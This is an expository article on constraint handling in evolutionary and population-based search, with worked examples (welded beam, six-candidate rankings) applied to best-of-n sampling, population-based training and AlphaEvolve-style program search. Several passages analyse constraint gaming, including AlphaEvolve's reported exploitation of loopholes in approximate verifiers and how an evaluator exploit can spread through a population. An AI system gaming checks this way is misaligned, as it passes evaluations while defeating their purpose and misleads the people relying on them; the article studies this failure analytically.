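# Selection pressure and constraint gaming in population-based training of AI systems

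## Selection under constraints, and where AI development uses it

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions to a problem by keeping a population of candidates. In each round, it scores them, discards the poorer ones and replaces them with altered copies of the better ones. Engineers and computer scientists have used such algorithms since the 1960s for work such as timetabling, designing machine parts and controlling robots. AI developers now use the same idea, or parts of it, to pick among a model's answers, to train groups of neural networks in parallel, and to improve programs that a language model writes.

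Nearly all of these searches have rules as well as a score. A machine part, for example, should be cheap but must not break. The search therefore needs a method for ranking candidates that follow the rules against candidates that break them, and every known method has weaknesses. The search may stall, or its population may shrink to near-copies of a few ancestors. Its winners may also be cases of constraint gaming, which means passing the check used to enforce a rule while defeating the rule's purpose. Most of what researchers know about these weaknesses comes from numerical design problems, and it is much less clear how far that knowledge applies to AI systems.

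### A beam that must not break

One standard test problem for these algorithms is the welded beam, a steel bar that is welded to a support at one end and carries a load at the other. *Engineering Optimisation by Cuckoo Search* (2010) describes each design by the width and length of the weld and the depth and thickness of the bar, and a formula calculates the cost from these four numbers. The steel in the bar accounts for about nine-tenths of the cost of a good design, so the cheapest beam is roughly the lightest. A design must also satisfy seven constraints. For instance, the bending stress in the bar may not exceed 30,000 pounds per square inch, and the free end may not sag by more than a quarter of an inch.

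An evolutionary algorithm might start from a hundred beams with random dimensions. An evaluator, in this case a set of formulas, calculates the cost and stresses of each. The algorithm then selects the better beams as parents and varies them. Mutation changes one dimension slightly, and crossover takes some dimensions from one parent and the rest from another. The evaluator scores the new beams, and the cycle repeats. Michalewicz, in *Heuristic Methods for Evolutionary Computation Techniques*, a survey from the mid-1990s, reduces every algorithm in the family to this loop of select, alter and evaluate. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, hold that evolution happens in any medium that combines replication, variation and selection. Michalewicz also observes that the evaluation is the algorithm's only link to the problem. Anything the engineer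 wants but leaves out of the evaluation has no influence on which beams survive.

Each beam is a candidate, and its cost is the objective, the number that selection is meant to lower. In other problems selection is meant to raise the objective, and "score" covers both cases. Each of the seven rules is a constraint. A beam that meets all seven is feasible, and any other beam is infeasible. The violation is the amount by which a beam exceeds a constraint's limit. If $g(x) \le 0$ means that design $x$ meets a constraint, then the violation is $\max\{0, g(x)\}$, which is zero for any design that complies. The bending stress is 504,000 divided by the thickness times the square of the depth, so a bar 9 inches deep and 0.2 inches thick has a stress of 31,111, which exceeds the limit of 30,000 by 1,111. At 0.21 inches thick, the stress drops to about 29,630 and the violation of this constraint is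 zero.

The size of a violation is a crude basis for comparing infeasible candidates. An algorithm that adds up violations has to decide how many pounds per square inch of excess stress count as much as a tenth of an inch of excess sag. A small violation also need not mean that a good feasible design is close by. Michalewicz gives the example of a knapsack that can hold a weight of 99. One packing weighs 100 and consists of five items of 20 each, so making it feasible means removing a fifth of the load. Another weighs 105 but includes a nearly worthless item of weight 6, and removing that item brings it down to 99. Comparing infeasible candidates with feasible ones is harder still, because a beam slightly over the stress limit may be close to the best design, while one that meets every limit may use far more steel than it needs. The rules for ranking candidates differ mostly in how they compare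 an infeasible candidate with a feasible one.

### Selection pressure as a number

Selection pressure is how strongly a better rank raises the chance that the algorithm keeps or copies a candidate. The designer of a search can set it. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and makes the best one a parent. Larger tournaments impose stronger selection, according to *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023).

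The usual way to measure the pressure is selection intensity. Cantú-Paz, in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, defines it as the rise in the population's mean score through selection, divided by the standard deviation of the scores before it:

$$I = \frac{\bar f_{\text{after}} - \bar f_{\text{before}}}{\sigma}$$

If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the algorithm keeps the top fraction $p$, the selection intensity is $I = \varphi(z)/p$, where $z$ is the point that cuts off the top $p$ of the standard normal curve and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve there. For the top 20%, $z$ is 0.84 and the height is 0.28, so the intensity is 1.40. If the costs of a population of beams average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the cheapest fifth will average about 3.6. Animal breeders use the same calculation, and Groen Kennisnet's *From selected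 proportion to selection intensity* gives them a table of intensities, including 0.80 for keeping the top half, 1.76 for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top hundredth.

According to a table from the University of Washington, the best of $n$ normal draws averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.07 for thirty-two. Each doubling adds less than the one before. The best of sixteen averages less than the top sixteenth of a large population, which averages about 1.97, because a sample of sixteen sometimes contains nothing outstanding. Constraints also lower the average. If the search discards half of the sixteen for breaking a rule, and breaking the rule is unrelated to the score, the best of the remaining eight averages 1.42.

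Selection intensity describes only the change in the mean, and Cantú-Paz warns that two algorithms of equal intensity can shrink a population's variance by different amounts. The figures above also assume roughly normal scores; when many candidates already have the maximum score, stronger selection has no better candidates to pick. Higher intensity makes a population converge sooner, which leaves it less time to explore, and it may settle on a poor solution. On a toy task in which a population of bit strings has to evolve into all ones, convergence takes about $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{l}/I$ rounds for strings of length $l$. For 500 bits, that is about 62 rounds with tournaments of two and 25 when the top fifth survives. Cantú-Paz notes that stronger selection needs larger populations to succeed. The choice of which candidates to delete also adds selection pressure, which is easy to overlook. An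 algorithm that picks parents at random but always deletes the worst candidates still selects strongly.

### Three procedures in AI development

Best-of-$n$ is the simplest case. A developer draws $n$ outputs from a model for the same prompt, an evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is one tournament of size $n$, so the numbers above apply. With sixteen outputs and normally distributed scores, the winning score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the model's mean score. The selection does not change the model or carry anything over to the next prompt. The constraint is usually a check on each output, such as a set of tests for code or a filter for harmful text, but sometimes the developer includes it in the score instead.

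Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced population-based training (PBT) in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network learns, such as the learning rate. Many networks train at once by gradient descent, each with its own settings. Periodically, the algorithm compares the networks, replaces a weak one's weights and settings with those of a stronger one, randomly adjusts the settings, and resumes training. The score used for selection can differ from the objective that gradient descent optimizes. In their translation experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues selected on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, because it was closer to what they wanted than the training objective. The published algorithm returns the network with the highest score and has no separate mechanism for constraints,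 so any condition beyond the compute budget has to be part of the evaluation.

In automated search over programs, a language model supplies the mutations. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system of this kind, on 67 mathematical problems. The language model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes changed versions, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the higher-scoring ones become material for the next round. In the mode they used most, each program was itself a search procedure with a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, and was scored by the best mathematical object it found. It could start from the best object found by earlier programs. Constraints took the form of the time budget, a penalty in the score, or a score of minus infinity for an illegal configuration.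 Search over AI agents follows the same loop, but what changes is the code and instructions that steer a model through a task.

| Procedure | Rounds | Inheritance | What varies | Usual constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | One | None | Random sampling from the model | A test or filter on each output, or a term in the score |
| PBT | Many, within one training run | Weights and settings | Settings by random change, weights by gradient descent | Computing budget; anything else only through the score |
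| Search over programs or agents | Many | Code, often with the best results so far | Code, which a language model rewrites | Time limit, penalty, or rejection of illegal results |

Inheritance lets a rare exploit spread through a population. Suppose one output in a hundred exploits a gap in the evaluator and scores above every honest output. In best-of-sixteen, at least one such output appears about 15% of the time, and the odds are the same for the next prompt. With inheritance, the exploit has to appear only once. In tournaments of two, the top candidate's copies roughly double each round while they are few, so they can fill a population of a hundred within about ten rounds if nothing disturbs the copying.

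### Slack, tolerance and defeated purpose

People often say that a search "exploits" its constraints, which can mean three quite different things. One of them is often what the search should do.

Slack is the room between a candidate and a limit. The best-known welded beam, as listed in *DIRECTGO* (2021), has a bar 9.0366 inches deep and 0.2057 inches thick. *DIRECTGO* counts only one constraint as active, meaning exactly at its limit: the weld can be no wider than the bar is thick. But with the full dimensions, the stress formulas give a bending stress of 30,000 and a shear stress in the weld of 13,600, both the maximum allowed. The design leaves slack only where using it could not save money, as with the sag, which is about 0.014 inches of the 0.25 allowed.

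As long as removing steel lowers the cost, the cheapest feasible beam must be at the limit of at least one constraint, because a beam with room to spare under all of them could be made slightly thinner. *Feasibility Preserving Constraint-Handling Strategies for Real Parameter Evolutionary Optimization* (2015) uses the same logic to build test problems. If the objective's own minimum lies inside the feasible region, the constraint changes nothing, but if it lies outside, the constrained optimum is on the boundary. An objective with several separate valleys is an exception, since its best feasible point may still be in the interior. Real design problems seem to behave this way too. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (2024) checked nine of them and found at least one constraint at its limit at every optimum, though often only a few, such as two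 of eleven for a speed reducer and one of twenty-one for a cantilever beam.

Boundary exploitation, the gathering of selected candidates at a limit, is therefore not by itself a sign that anything has gone wrong. It becomes dangerous when the limit was set without a safety margin. If the limit is 30,000 and steel from a bad batch fails at 29,000, most random designs would survive, but the optimised one would fail because selection has pushed it to the limit. The fault is in the limit, but selection makes the failure more likely.

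Checkers commonly accept violations below some small threshold, called the tolerance, because computers work with rounded numbers and can rarely meet an equation exactly. Rounding the best-known beam's dimensions to four decimal places brings its bending stress to about 30,004.5, which makes the beam strictly infeasible and very slightly cheaper. Whether it passes depends on the tolerance. For practical purposes the beam is as strong as before. But in a search for mathematical records the same margin can matter a great deal, since a new record may beat the old one by less than the tolerance.

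A candidate defeats the purpose of a constraint when it passes the check but lacks the property the check was meant to secure. For example, a stress check that samples ten points along the bar could pass a design with a deep notch between two of them. Georgiev and colleagues report something similar, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems required a condition such as positivity to hold everywhere, but the verifier tested a discrete version of it, and AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the approximation. Other loopholes came from unreliable answers by cheap language models that were part of the problem setup.

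A check at sample points can pass a function that falls slightly below zero between two points, which only uses a tolerance, or one that falls far below zero there, which defeats the requirement. One practical way to tell them apart is to tighten the check and repair the candidate as little as possible. The rounded beam needs a few ten-thousandths of an inch more steel and costs almost the same, whereas filling in the notch removes everything it had saved.

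### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs establish results with certainty, but only for the algorithm and function they cover, which are usually far simpler than those used in practice. Benchmark experiments use problems like the welded beam, where researchers know the best answer and can run many repeats, so they can count how often a ranking rule stalls or loses diversity. These experiments reveal little about constraint gaming, because the welded beam's constraint is nothing more than its formula, so a design can't satisfy the formula while defeating the constraint's purpose.

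Experiments on AI systems do have that gap between check and purpose. They also cost much more per run, and with only a few runs, a difference between two methods may be luck. Case reports show that a failure can happen, and often how, but not how frequently. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists for surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, which gives no information about the searches in which no surprise occurred. To measure a rate, someone has to go through the logged candidates of a search and count the ones that gamed a constraint. The count applies only to that search and that evaluator, and it misses any trick the auditor fails to recognise.

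## Rules for ranking feasible against infeasible candidates

A search can sort its candidates by score or by how far they violate the constraints, but selection needs a single ranking. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to produce one. *Constraint handling techniques for metaheuristics* (Lagaros, Kournoutos and colleagues, 2023) reviews almost 60 studies of such methods and points out that none guarantees that a search will end at the best feasible solution. Most of the methods vary or combine a few basic rules, which rank even a handful of candidates very differently.

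Suppose a population has six candidates and one constraint, and higher scores are better. (Most of the original papers lower a cost instead, which reverses some signs in their formulas.)

| Candidate | Score | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 0.5 |
| D | 95 | 4 |
| E | 40 | 0 |
| F | 75 | 0.1 |

A is the best feasible candidate, so it would be the answer if the search stopped now. If the search continues, F may be the more useful parent. It scores five points more than A and violates the constraint by only 0.1, so a small mutation might turn it into a feasible candidate that scores above 70. D has the highest score, but its violation is forty times F's, and its whole score may come from violating the constraint.

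The six candidates form 15 pairs. In 12 of them, the candidate with the higher score also has the higher violation, so the score favors one candidate and the constraint favors the other. The other three pairs are those among the feasible candidates A, B and E, which every rule ranks by score.

### Rejecting everything infeasible

The simplest rule, known as the death penalty, deletes every infeasible candidate or gives it the worst possible score. It leaves A, B and E, in that order, and removes F along with D. AlphaEvolve's score of minus infinity for illegal configurations is a death penalty, and so is a filter that discards failing outputs before a best-of-$n$ choice.

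Rejecting every infeasible candidate takes little computation, because the algorithm doesn't have to measure how badly each one fails. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, describes the usual procedure, which is to keep generating new candidates until one is feasible. That can take a long time if feasible candidates are rare. If the initial population contains none, every candidate has the same score and selection can't favor any of them.

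The death penalty also discards whatever infeasible candidates could have contributed. Michalewicz thinks it may work reasonably well when the feasible region is a large part of the search space and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two feasible points stays inside the region. In other cases, the search can often reach the optimum more easily by passing through infeasible regions, which the death penalty prevents.

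### Penalties, and the coefficient at which a pair flips

A penalty lowers a candidate's score by an amount that grows with its violation. Coello Coello traces the idea to the mathematician Richard Courant in the 1940s, so it is older than evolutionary algorithms. A common form squares the violation $v$ and multiplies it by a penalty coefficient $r$:

$$s_r(x) = s(x) - r\,v(x)^2$$

With $r = 1$, C drops from 90 to 89.75, D from 95 to 79, and F from 75 to 74.99. The ranking is C, D, F, A, B, E, so all three infeasible candidates rank ahead of the best feasible one. With $r = 100$, C drops to 65, D to −1,505, and F to 74, and the ranking becomes F, A, C, B, E, D. The penalty is static if $r$ stays the same for the whole run.

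Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, explain such changes with what they call the critical penalty coefficient. It is the value of $r$ at which two neighbours in the ranking have equal penalised scores:

$$r^* = \frac{s(x) - s(y)}{v(x)^2 - v(y)^2}$$

For F and A, this is 5 divided by 0.01, or 500. F ranks above A below 500 because of its higher score, but falls behind A above 500 because of its violation. C loses its lead over A at 20 divided by 0.25, or 80, and D at about 1.6.

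F keeps its advantage longest because squaring a small violation makes it tiny. If exceeding the limit earns 50 points per unit, as it does between A and F, any violation smaller than $50/r$ gains more points than the penalty removes. Raising $r$ lowers this threshold, but a squared penalty always leaves some small violation profitable.

The lowest critical coefficient in this population is about 0.32 (for D and C), and the highest is 3,500 (for F and E). If $r$ is below 0.32, the ranking is D, C, F, A, B, E, as if there were no constraint. Runarsson and Yao call this underpenalization. If $r$ is above 3,500, the ranking is A, B, E, F, C, D, which they call overpenalization. Every feasible candidate then ranks above every infeasible one, and the score no longer affects where an infeasible candidate ranks. Each of the 12 conflicting pairs flips at its own value of $r$ within these bounds,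 so the six candidates have 13 possible rankings. As $r$ increases, D ranks first until 0.32, C until 62.5, F until 500, and A after that.

If the penalty for violating constraints is too small, the search can end at an infeasible solution. A penalty that is too large usually gives a feasible solution, but it may be a poor one, because the search settles in the first feasible region it finds and cannot cross to a better one. In *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, Deb (1998) got both failures on the welded beam problem by changing only the penalty coefficient $r$.

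The bounds also change with the population. If C and D die out, the remaining conflicts are between F and the three feasible candidates, and the lowest critical coefficient becomes 500. A coefficient of 100, which struck a balance before, now results in underpenalization.

Michalewicz reports a rule of thumb called the minimal penalty rule, which sets the penalty just high enough that no infeasible candidate ranks best, slightly over 500 in this case. Coello Coello notes that the rule is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance where the boundary of the feasible region lies. Often the constraint is the output of a simulation, so there is no formula to inspect.

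The choice is even harder when there are several constraints. One static method, by Homaifar and colleagues, sets a separate coefficient for each level of violation of each constraint, and Coello Coello counts 30 parameters for a problem with six constraints and two levels. Counting the broken constraints avoids most of these settings, but it would give F and D the same penalty. Deb divides each violation by the constraint's limit, so a single coefficient is enough. A bending stress of 31,111 against a limit of 30,000 becomes a violation of 0.037, which can be added to an excess sag expressed in the same way. This solves the problem of units, but it also treats 4% too much stress as equal to 4% too much sag, which an engineer might dispute.

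#### Coefficients that change during the run

A dynamic penalty starts low and rises by a fixed schedule. Joines and Houck proposed one in 1994 in which the coefficient in generation $t$ is

$$r(t) = (0.5\,t)^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ equal to 1 or 2. Suppose the six candidates stayed in the population throughout. With $\alpha = 2$, D would lead in the first generation, C from the second to the fifteenth, F from the sixteenth to the forty-fourth, and A from then on. With $\alpha = 1$, A would not take the lead until after generation 1,000. A run of a few hundred generations would end with an infeasible candidate on top.

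While the penalty coefficient is low, the population moves towards the best score regardless of the constraint. Runarsson and Yao expect raising the coefficient over time to work well if the best solution without the constraint is close to the best one with it. They expect it to work badly if the two are far apart, because the early generations then lead the population away from the answer.

An adaptive penalty adjusts the coefficient according to how the search is going. In Bean and Hadj-Alouane's version, the algorithm divides $r$ by a constant $\beta_1$ if the best candidate was feasible in each of the last $k$ generations, multiplies $r$ by a smaller constant $\beta_2$ if it was infeasible in all of them, and otherwise leaves $r$ unchanged. With $k = 1$, $\beta_1 = 3$, $\beta_2 = 2$ and a starting value of 100, F leads at first, so $r$ doubles to 200, then 400, then 800. Then A leads,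 and $r$ falls to 267. F leads again, and $r$ rises to 533. The coefficient keeps crossing 500, the value given by the minimal penalty rule, without anyone having to know that value beforehand.

Smith and Tate scaled the penalty by the gap between the best score overall and the best feasible score, here 95 minus 70. A candidate loses

$$(95 - 70)\left(\frac{v}{\text{NFT}}\right)^{k}$$

points, where NFT, the near-feasibility threshold, is the violation that the user still regards as close to feasible, and $k$ is here an exponent that sets the severity. With a threshold of 0.2 and an exponent of 2, F loses 6.25 points and ends just below A. With a threshold of 0.3 it loses 2.8 and stays above. Coello Coello's objection to adaptive penalties in general is that they replace one hard-to-set number with others, such as $k$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, or the threshold. That is fair, but the new numbers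 are probably less delicate. The multipliers in the example could change a good deal and $r$ would still hover around 500.

### Feasible candidates first

Deb's method, which appeared in a journal in 2000, does away with the coefficient. It selects parents by tournaments of two, and three rules decide each tournament:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better score wins.
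3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The algorithm never has to weigh score against violation, because no comparison uses both. Deb also writes the rules as a single function, which for scores that should be high is

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} s(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is feasible} \\ s_{\min} - v(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score among the feasible candidates in the population, which is E's 40. F then counts as 39.9, C as 39.5 and D as 36, so the ranking is A, B, E, F, C, D. The search can also skip scoring infeasible candidates, which saves time if scoring is slow. Powell and Skolnick had used a similar ordering in 1993, but their formula still contained a coefficient.

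The feasibility rules are what Runarsson and Yao call overpenalization, since they produce the same ranking as any $r$ above 3,500. Michalewicz, writing about the earlier version, doubted that a mediocre feasible candidate should always outrank an infeasible one right next to the optimum. Candidates E and F are such a pair. E ranks above F even though E's 40 points are the worst score in the population.

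The rules can also reduce diversity. The first feasible candidate in an otherwise infeasible population wins every tournament it enters, whatever its score, and its descendants can take over the population before the search finds a second feasible region. Deb observed such takeovers with large penalties and therefore combined the rules with niching, a family of techniques that limit competition between dissimilar candidates. Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022), in *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, list premature convergence as the method's main weakness and say that the method sometimes needs higher mutation rates than usual.

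The epsilon-constrained method softens the feasibility rules by pretending for a while that small violations do not exist. Takahama and Sakai (2008), in *Constrained Optimization by ε Constrained Differential Evolution with Dynamic ε-Level Control*, give the definition, for a method that they had introduced in 2005. For a chosen level $\varepsilon$, candidate $x$ ranks above candidate $y$ if

$$\begin{cases} s(x) > s(y) & \text{when } v(x), v(y) \le \varepsilon \text{ or } v(x) = v(y) \\ v(x) < v(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

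With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, F counts as feasible and its 75 points put it first, so the ranking is F, A, B, E, C, D. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero restores the feasibility rules, and setting it to infinity ranks candidates by score alone.

A fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero is simply a looser constraint, so the algorithm has to shrink it. In the basic schedule,

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon(0)\left(1 - \frac{t}{T_c}\right)^{c}$$

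until generation $T_c$, and zero afterwards. Suppose $\varepsilon$ starts at 0.5, $T_c$ is 100 and the exponent $c$ is 2. C leads at the very start, F leads up to generation 55, and A leads from generation 56. Takahama and Sakai take the starting level from the initial population by sorting it and using the violation of the candidate a fifth of the way down. A stricter start finds feasible candidates quickly but reaches the optimum less reliably, and a looser one wastes time. They also describe a dynamic schedule, which lowers $\varepsilon$ faster when the population's violations are falling fast enough. By their account many problems need no schedule and do well with $\varepsilon$ at zero throughout. The relaxation matters most for equality constraints, where the feasible region is so thin that random candidates practically never land in it.

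Selection does not favour feasibility within the tolerated band. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a violation of 0.19 carries no penalty, but one of 0.21 puts a candidate behind E. Where breaking the constraint raises the score, selection will probably gather candidates at the relaxed limit, and the schedule then has to move them back by shrinking $\varepsilon$. An ordinary checker's tolerance works like an $\varepsilon$ that never shrinks, so candidates can stay at its limit.

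### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao concluded that a penalty method only sets a balance between score and violation, and does so indirectly. Their own method sets the balance with a single probability, $P_f$. If both candidates are feasible, the algorithm compares them by score. Otherwise, it compares them by score with probability $P_f$ and by violation with probability $1 - P_f$.

The comparisons take place inside a bubble sort. The algorithm starts from a random order, goes down the list comparing each candidate with the next, and swaps the two if the second one wins. Suppose $P_f$ is 0.45 and the starting order is E, D, A, C, B, F. For each pair that includes an infeasible candidate, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares the pair by score if the number is below 0.45. One sweep might go as follows.

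| Pair | Random number | Compared by | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and D | 0.30 | Score | D, E, A, C, B, F |
| E and A | None needed | Score | D, A, E, C, B, F |
| E and C | 0.71 | Violation | D, A, E, C, B, F |
| C and B | 0.62 | Violation | D, A, E, B, C, F |
| C and F | 0.12 | Score | D, A, E, B, C, F |

D has risen to the top because of one lucky draw. In the next sweep, draws of 0.80 and 0.52 would drop it below A and then below E. The algorithm stops when a sweep changes nothing or when it has made as many sweeps as there are candidates. It then keeps the top part of the list.

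Runarsson and Yao write the chance that a candidate wins a comparison involving at least one infeasible candidate as

$$P_w = P_{fw}\,P_f + P_{\phi w}\,(1 - P_f)$$

where $P_{fw}$ is its chance of winning on score and $P_{\phi w}$ its chance of winning on violation. F beats A on score and loses on violation, so its chance is $1 \times 0.45 + 0 \times 0.55$, or 45%. A value of $P_f = 0$ gives overpenalization and $P_f = 1$ gives underpenalization.

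If $P_f$ were exactly one half, score and violation would have equal influence. The search must end with a feasible answer, so Runarsson and Yao keep $P_f$ below one half, and used 0.45 in their main experiments. The effect of this small bias grows with the number of comparisons. A candidate that wins each comparison with probability 0.45 wins the majority of 9 comparisons 38% of the time, the majority of 101 about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time. With unlimited sweeps, any $P_f$ below one half would end in overpenalization, so they fix the number of sweeps at the population size and adjust only $P_f$.

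The method needs no schedule or units, and an infeasible candidate with a good score always has some chance of surviving. But a single comparison ignores the size of the difference. D, with a violation of 4, has the same 45% chance of beating A as F, with a violation of 0.1. F does better than D only because it is also compared with C and D, and beats each of them 55% of the time.

### Violation as a second objective

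Another approach replaces the single ranking with two objectives, maximizing the score and minimizing the violation. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both and strictly better on at least one. A dominates B and E, which have the same violation as A but lower scores. No candidate dominates A, F, C or D, because each of these four beats each of the others on either score or violation.

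This avoids setting an arbitrary exchange rate between score and violation, or between constraints if each one is a separate objective. But it does not rank the 12 conflicting pairs that made ranking difficult, and a search for a feasible answer has to prefer one of A and D to the other. Runarsson and Yao object that multi-objective optimisation is no easier than the original problem, because the search still has to balance the objectives.

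Surry and Radcliffe (1997), in *The COMOGA Method*, describe an algorithm that decides at random, each time it chooses between candidates, whether to compare them by score alone or by constraint violation alone. For violation, it can rank each candidate by how many others dominate it across the separate constraints. It then adjusts the odds to keep a fixed share of the population feasible. With a target of one third, the present population, which is half feasible, would have too many feasible candidates, so the algorithm would make more of its choices by score. COMOGA thus resembles stochastic ranking with a $P_f$ adjusted by feedback, although Runarsson and Yao stress that their probability works inside a ranking of the whole population and needs no adaptation.

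### Separate populations

An algorithm can also avoid comparing feasible with infeasible candidates by keeping them in separate populations, as Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008) do in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*. Their algorithm selects parents in the feasible population by score alone, so A comes before B and B before E. It selects parents in the infeasible population by violation alone, so F comes before C and C before D. Parents breed only within their own population, but the algorithm tests every child for feasibility and places it in the matching population. An earlier paper by Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues, *Exploring a Two-Population Genetic Algorithm*, describes the same arrangement as two markets with different currencies of fitness and refers to previous work on knapsack problems.

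The infeasible population drifts towards the boundary of the feasible region, where the optimum often lies, and keeps producing some feasible offspring. Kimbrough and colleagues also argue that these offspring tend to differ from the existing feasible candidates, and so add variety, because their parents were never selected by score. The search can begin without any feasible candidates, and in one of their applications it ran for more than 2,500 generations before finding one.

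The drawback is that C's 90 points don't affect its rank, since only its violation counts. If the optimum lies well inside the feasible region, most of the computation for the second population is wasted. Kimbrough and colleagues expect trouble if there are also nearly optimal solutions close to the boundary, because the search might settle on those. They suggest the death penalty might do better in that case.

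Le Riche and colleagues had earlier used two populations differently, in what they called a segregated genetic algorithm. It ranks the candidates once with a light penalty and once with a heavy one, and takes parents from the top of both lists. With coefficients of 1 and 1,000, C would head the first list and A the second, so crossover could combine a high-scoring candidate that breaks the rule with the best one that keeps it. Coello Coello notes that someone still has to choose the two coefficients.

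### Repair

Repair turns an infeasible candidate into a nearby feasible one before scoring it, so the size of the violation matters only through how much removing it changes the score. If repair lowered F's score by two points, to 73, F would rank first. If D's lead came from breaking the rule, D would lose most of its 95 points. These effects depend on the candidates' designs and can't be determined from the scores and violations in the table.

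Michalewicz describes a general-purpose version called Genocop III, which keeps a second population of fully feasible reference points. To repair an infeasible point $s$, it picks a feasible reference point $q$ and tries points on the line between them,

$$z = a\,s + (1 - a)\,q$$

with $a$ equal to one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on until $z$ is feasible. Consider the bending limit alone, and the beam 9 inches deep and 0.2 inches thick that exceeds it. If the reference beam has the same depth and is 0.24 inches thick, the midpoint is 0.22 inches, which brings the stress down to about 28,300. The first attempt succeeds, but it adds more steel than necessary, as 0.2075 inches would have been enough. A better reference point or a finer search along the line would give this beam a better score, so the ranking depends partly on the quality of the repair.

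An algorithm that repairs infeasible candidates may use the repaired version only for scoring, or it may also replace the original with it in the population. Replacement often makes the search faster, but it can also lead to a local optimum that scoring alone would have avoided. Orvosh and Davis recommended replacing the original in 5% of repairs for problems with discrete choices, while Michalewicz found 15% best in early numerical tests with Genocop III and suspects that the right figure varies from problem to problem. Each type of problem also needs its own repair procedure, and for many timetabling problems, repairing an infeasible schedule can be as hard as solving the original problem.

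### Where the selection pressure falls

Runarsson and Yao suggest measuring a rule's balance by counting how many neighbouring pairs in the ranking are decided by score and how many by violation. With six candidates, it is easy to count all 12 conflicting pairs and to calculate the effect on the survivors. Before selection, the six average 71.7 points, with a standard deviation of 18.4 and a mean violation of 0.77. If the search keeps the top three, the results are as follows.

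| Rule | Ranking | Conflicts decided by score | Mean score of top three | Mean violation of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, $r = 1$ | C, D, F, A, B, E | 11 of 12 | 86.7 | 1.53 |
| Penalty, $r = 100$ | F, A, C, B, E, D | 5 of 12 | 78.3 | 0.20 |
| Epsilon level of 0.2 | F, A, B, E, C, D | 3 of 12 | 68.3 | 0.03 |
| Feasibility rules | A, B, E, F, C, D | 0 of 12 | 56.7 | 0 |

All four rules select equally hard by the usual measure, since each discards half the population, but their selection intensity on the score ranges from +0.81 with the light penalty to −0.81 with the feasibility rules. Under the feasibility rules, survivors score 15 points less on average than the population they came from, because all the selection pressure goes to feasibility. Once every candidate is feasible, the same rules select only on the score. Readers can therefore infer little from a tournament size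 or survival rate about how strongly a constrained search selects for its objective, unless they also know the ranking rule and the share of feasible candidates.

Stochastic ranking uses score to decide an average of 45% of comparisons between feasible and infeasible candidates. COMOGA also decides a share of them by score, but keeps adjusting that share through feedback. In methods with two populations, one breeds only for score and the other only for feasibility, so the designer sets the balance between the two criteria by choosing the population sizes.

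All these rules rely on the violation that the evaluator records. Suppose a seventh candidate, G, scores 99 by defeating the purpose of the constraint in a way that the check misses. Its recorded violation is zero, so it dominates the other six, and every rule ranks it first or ties it for first. The death penalty does not discard it, and a repair procedure leaves it unchanged. A stricter rule widens G's lead, because it pushes down the infeasible candidates that came closest to G's score. With $r = 1$, G leads the runner-up, C, by about 9 points, and under the feasibility rules it leads A by 29.

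## What mathematical analysis proves about constrained search

A ranking rule, which decides which of two candidates wins a comparison, does not show whether the search will reach the best feasible candidate or how long that will take. For very simple algorithms on very simple problems, mathematicians can prove answers to both questions. Some proofs count the steps that a search over bit strings needs, and others follow a search over real numbers as it moves alongside a constraint boundary.

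Several of these proofs use a penalty large enough to be equivalent to the feasibility rules, so their results also apply to those rules. *A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems* (Zhou and He, 2007) also showed this equivalence.

### One parent and one child

Mathematical analyses usually study the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, or (1+1) EA. Its population is a single string of $n$ bits, where each bit might indicate whether an item is selected. In each step, the algorithm copies the string and flips each bit of the copy with probability $1/n$. The copy replaces the original if it is at least as good. The running time is the number of strings the algorithm evaluates before it first finds the optimum.

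The algorithm flips one bit per step on average. With 100 bits, it flips one particular bit and no others about once in 270 steps, and two particular bits and no others about once in 27,000. Many of the proofs depend on how many particular bits must flip together before the algorithm accepts a change.

### A trap along the constraint

*Runtime Analysis of Single- and Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Chance Constrained Optimization* (Neumann and Witt, 2022) gives an example in which that number is enormous. The task is to pick at least $k$ of $n$ items with uncertain weights, minimizing the ceiling that the total weight will stay under with a chosen probability. If the weights are independent and normally distributed, the ceiling is the total weight's mean plus a constant times its standard deviation. The proof sets the constant to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about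 84%.

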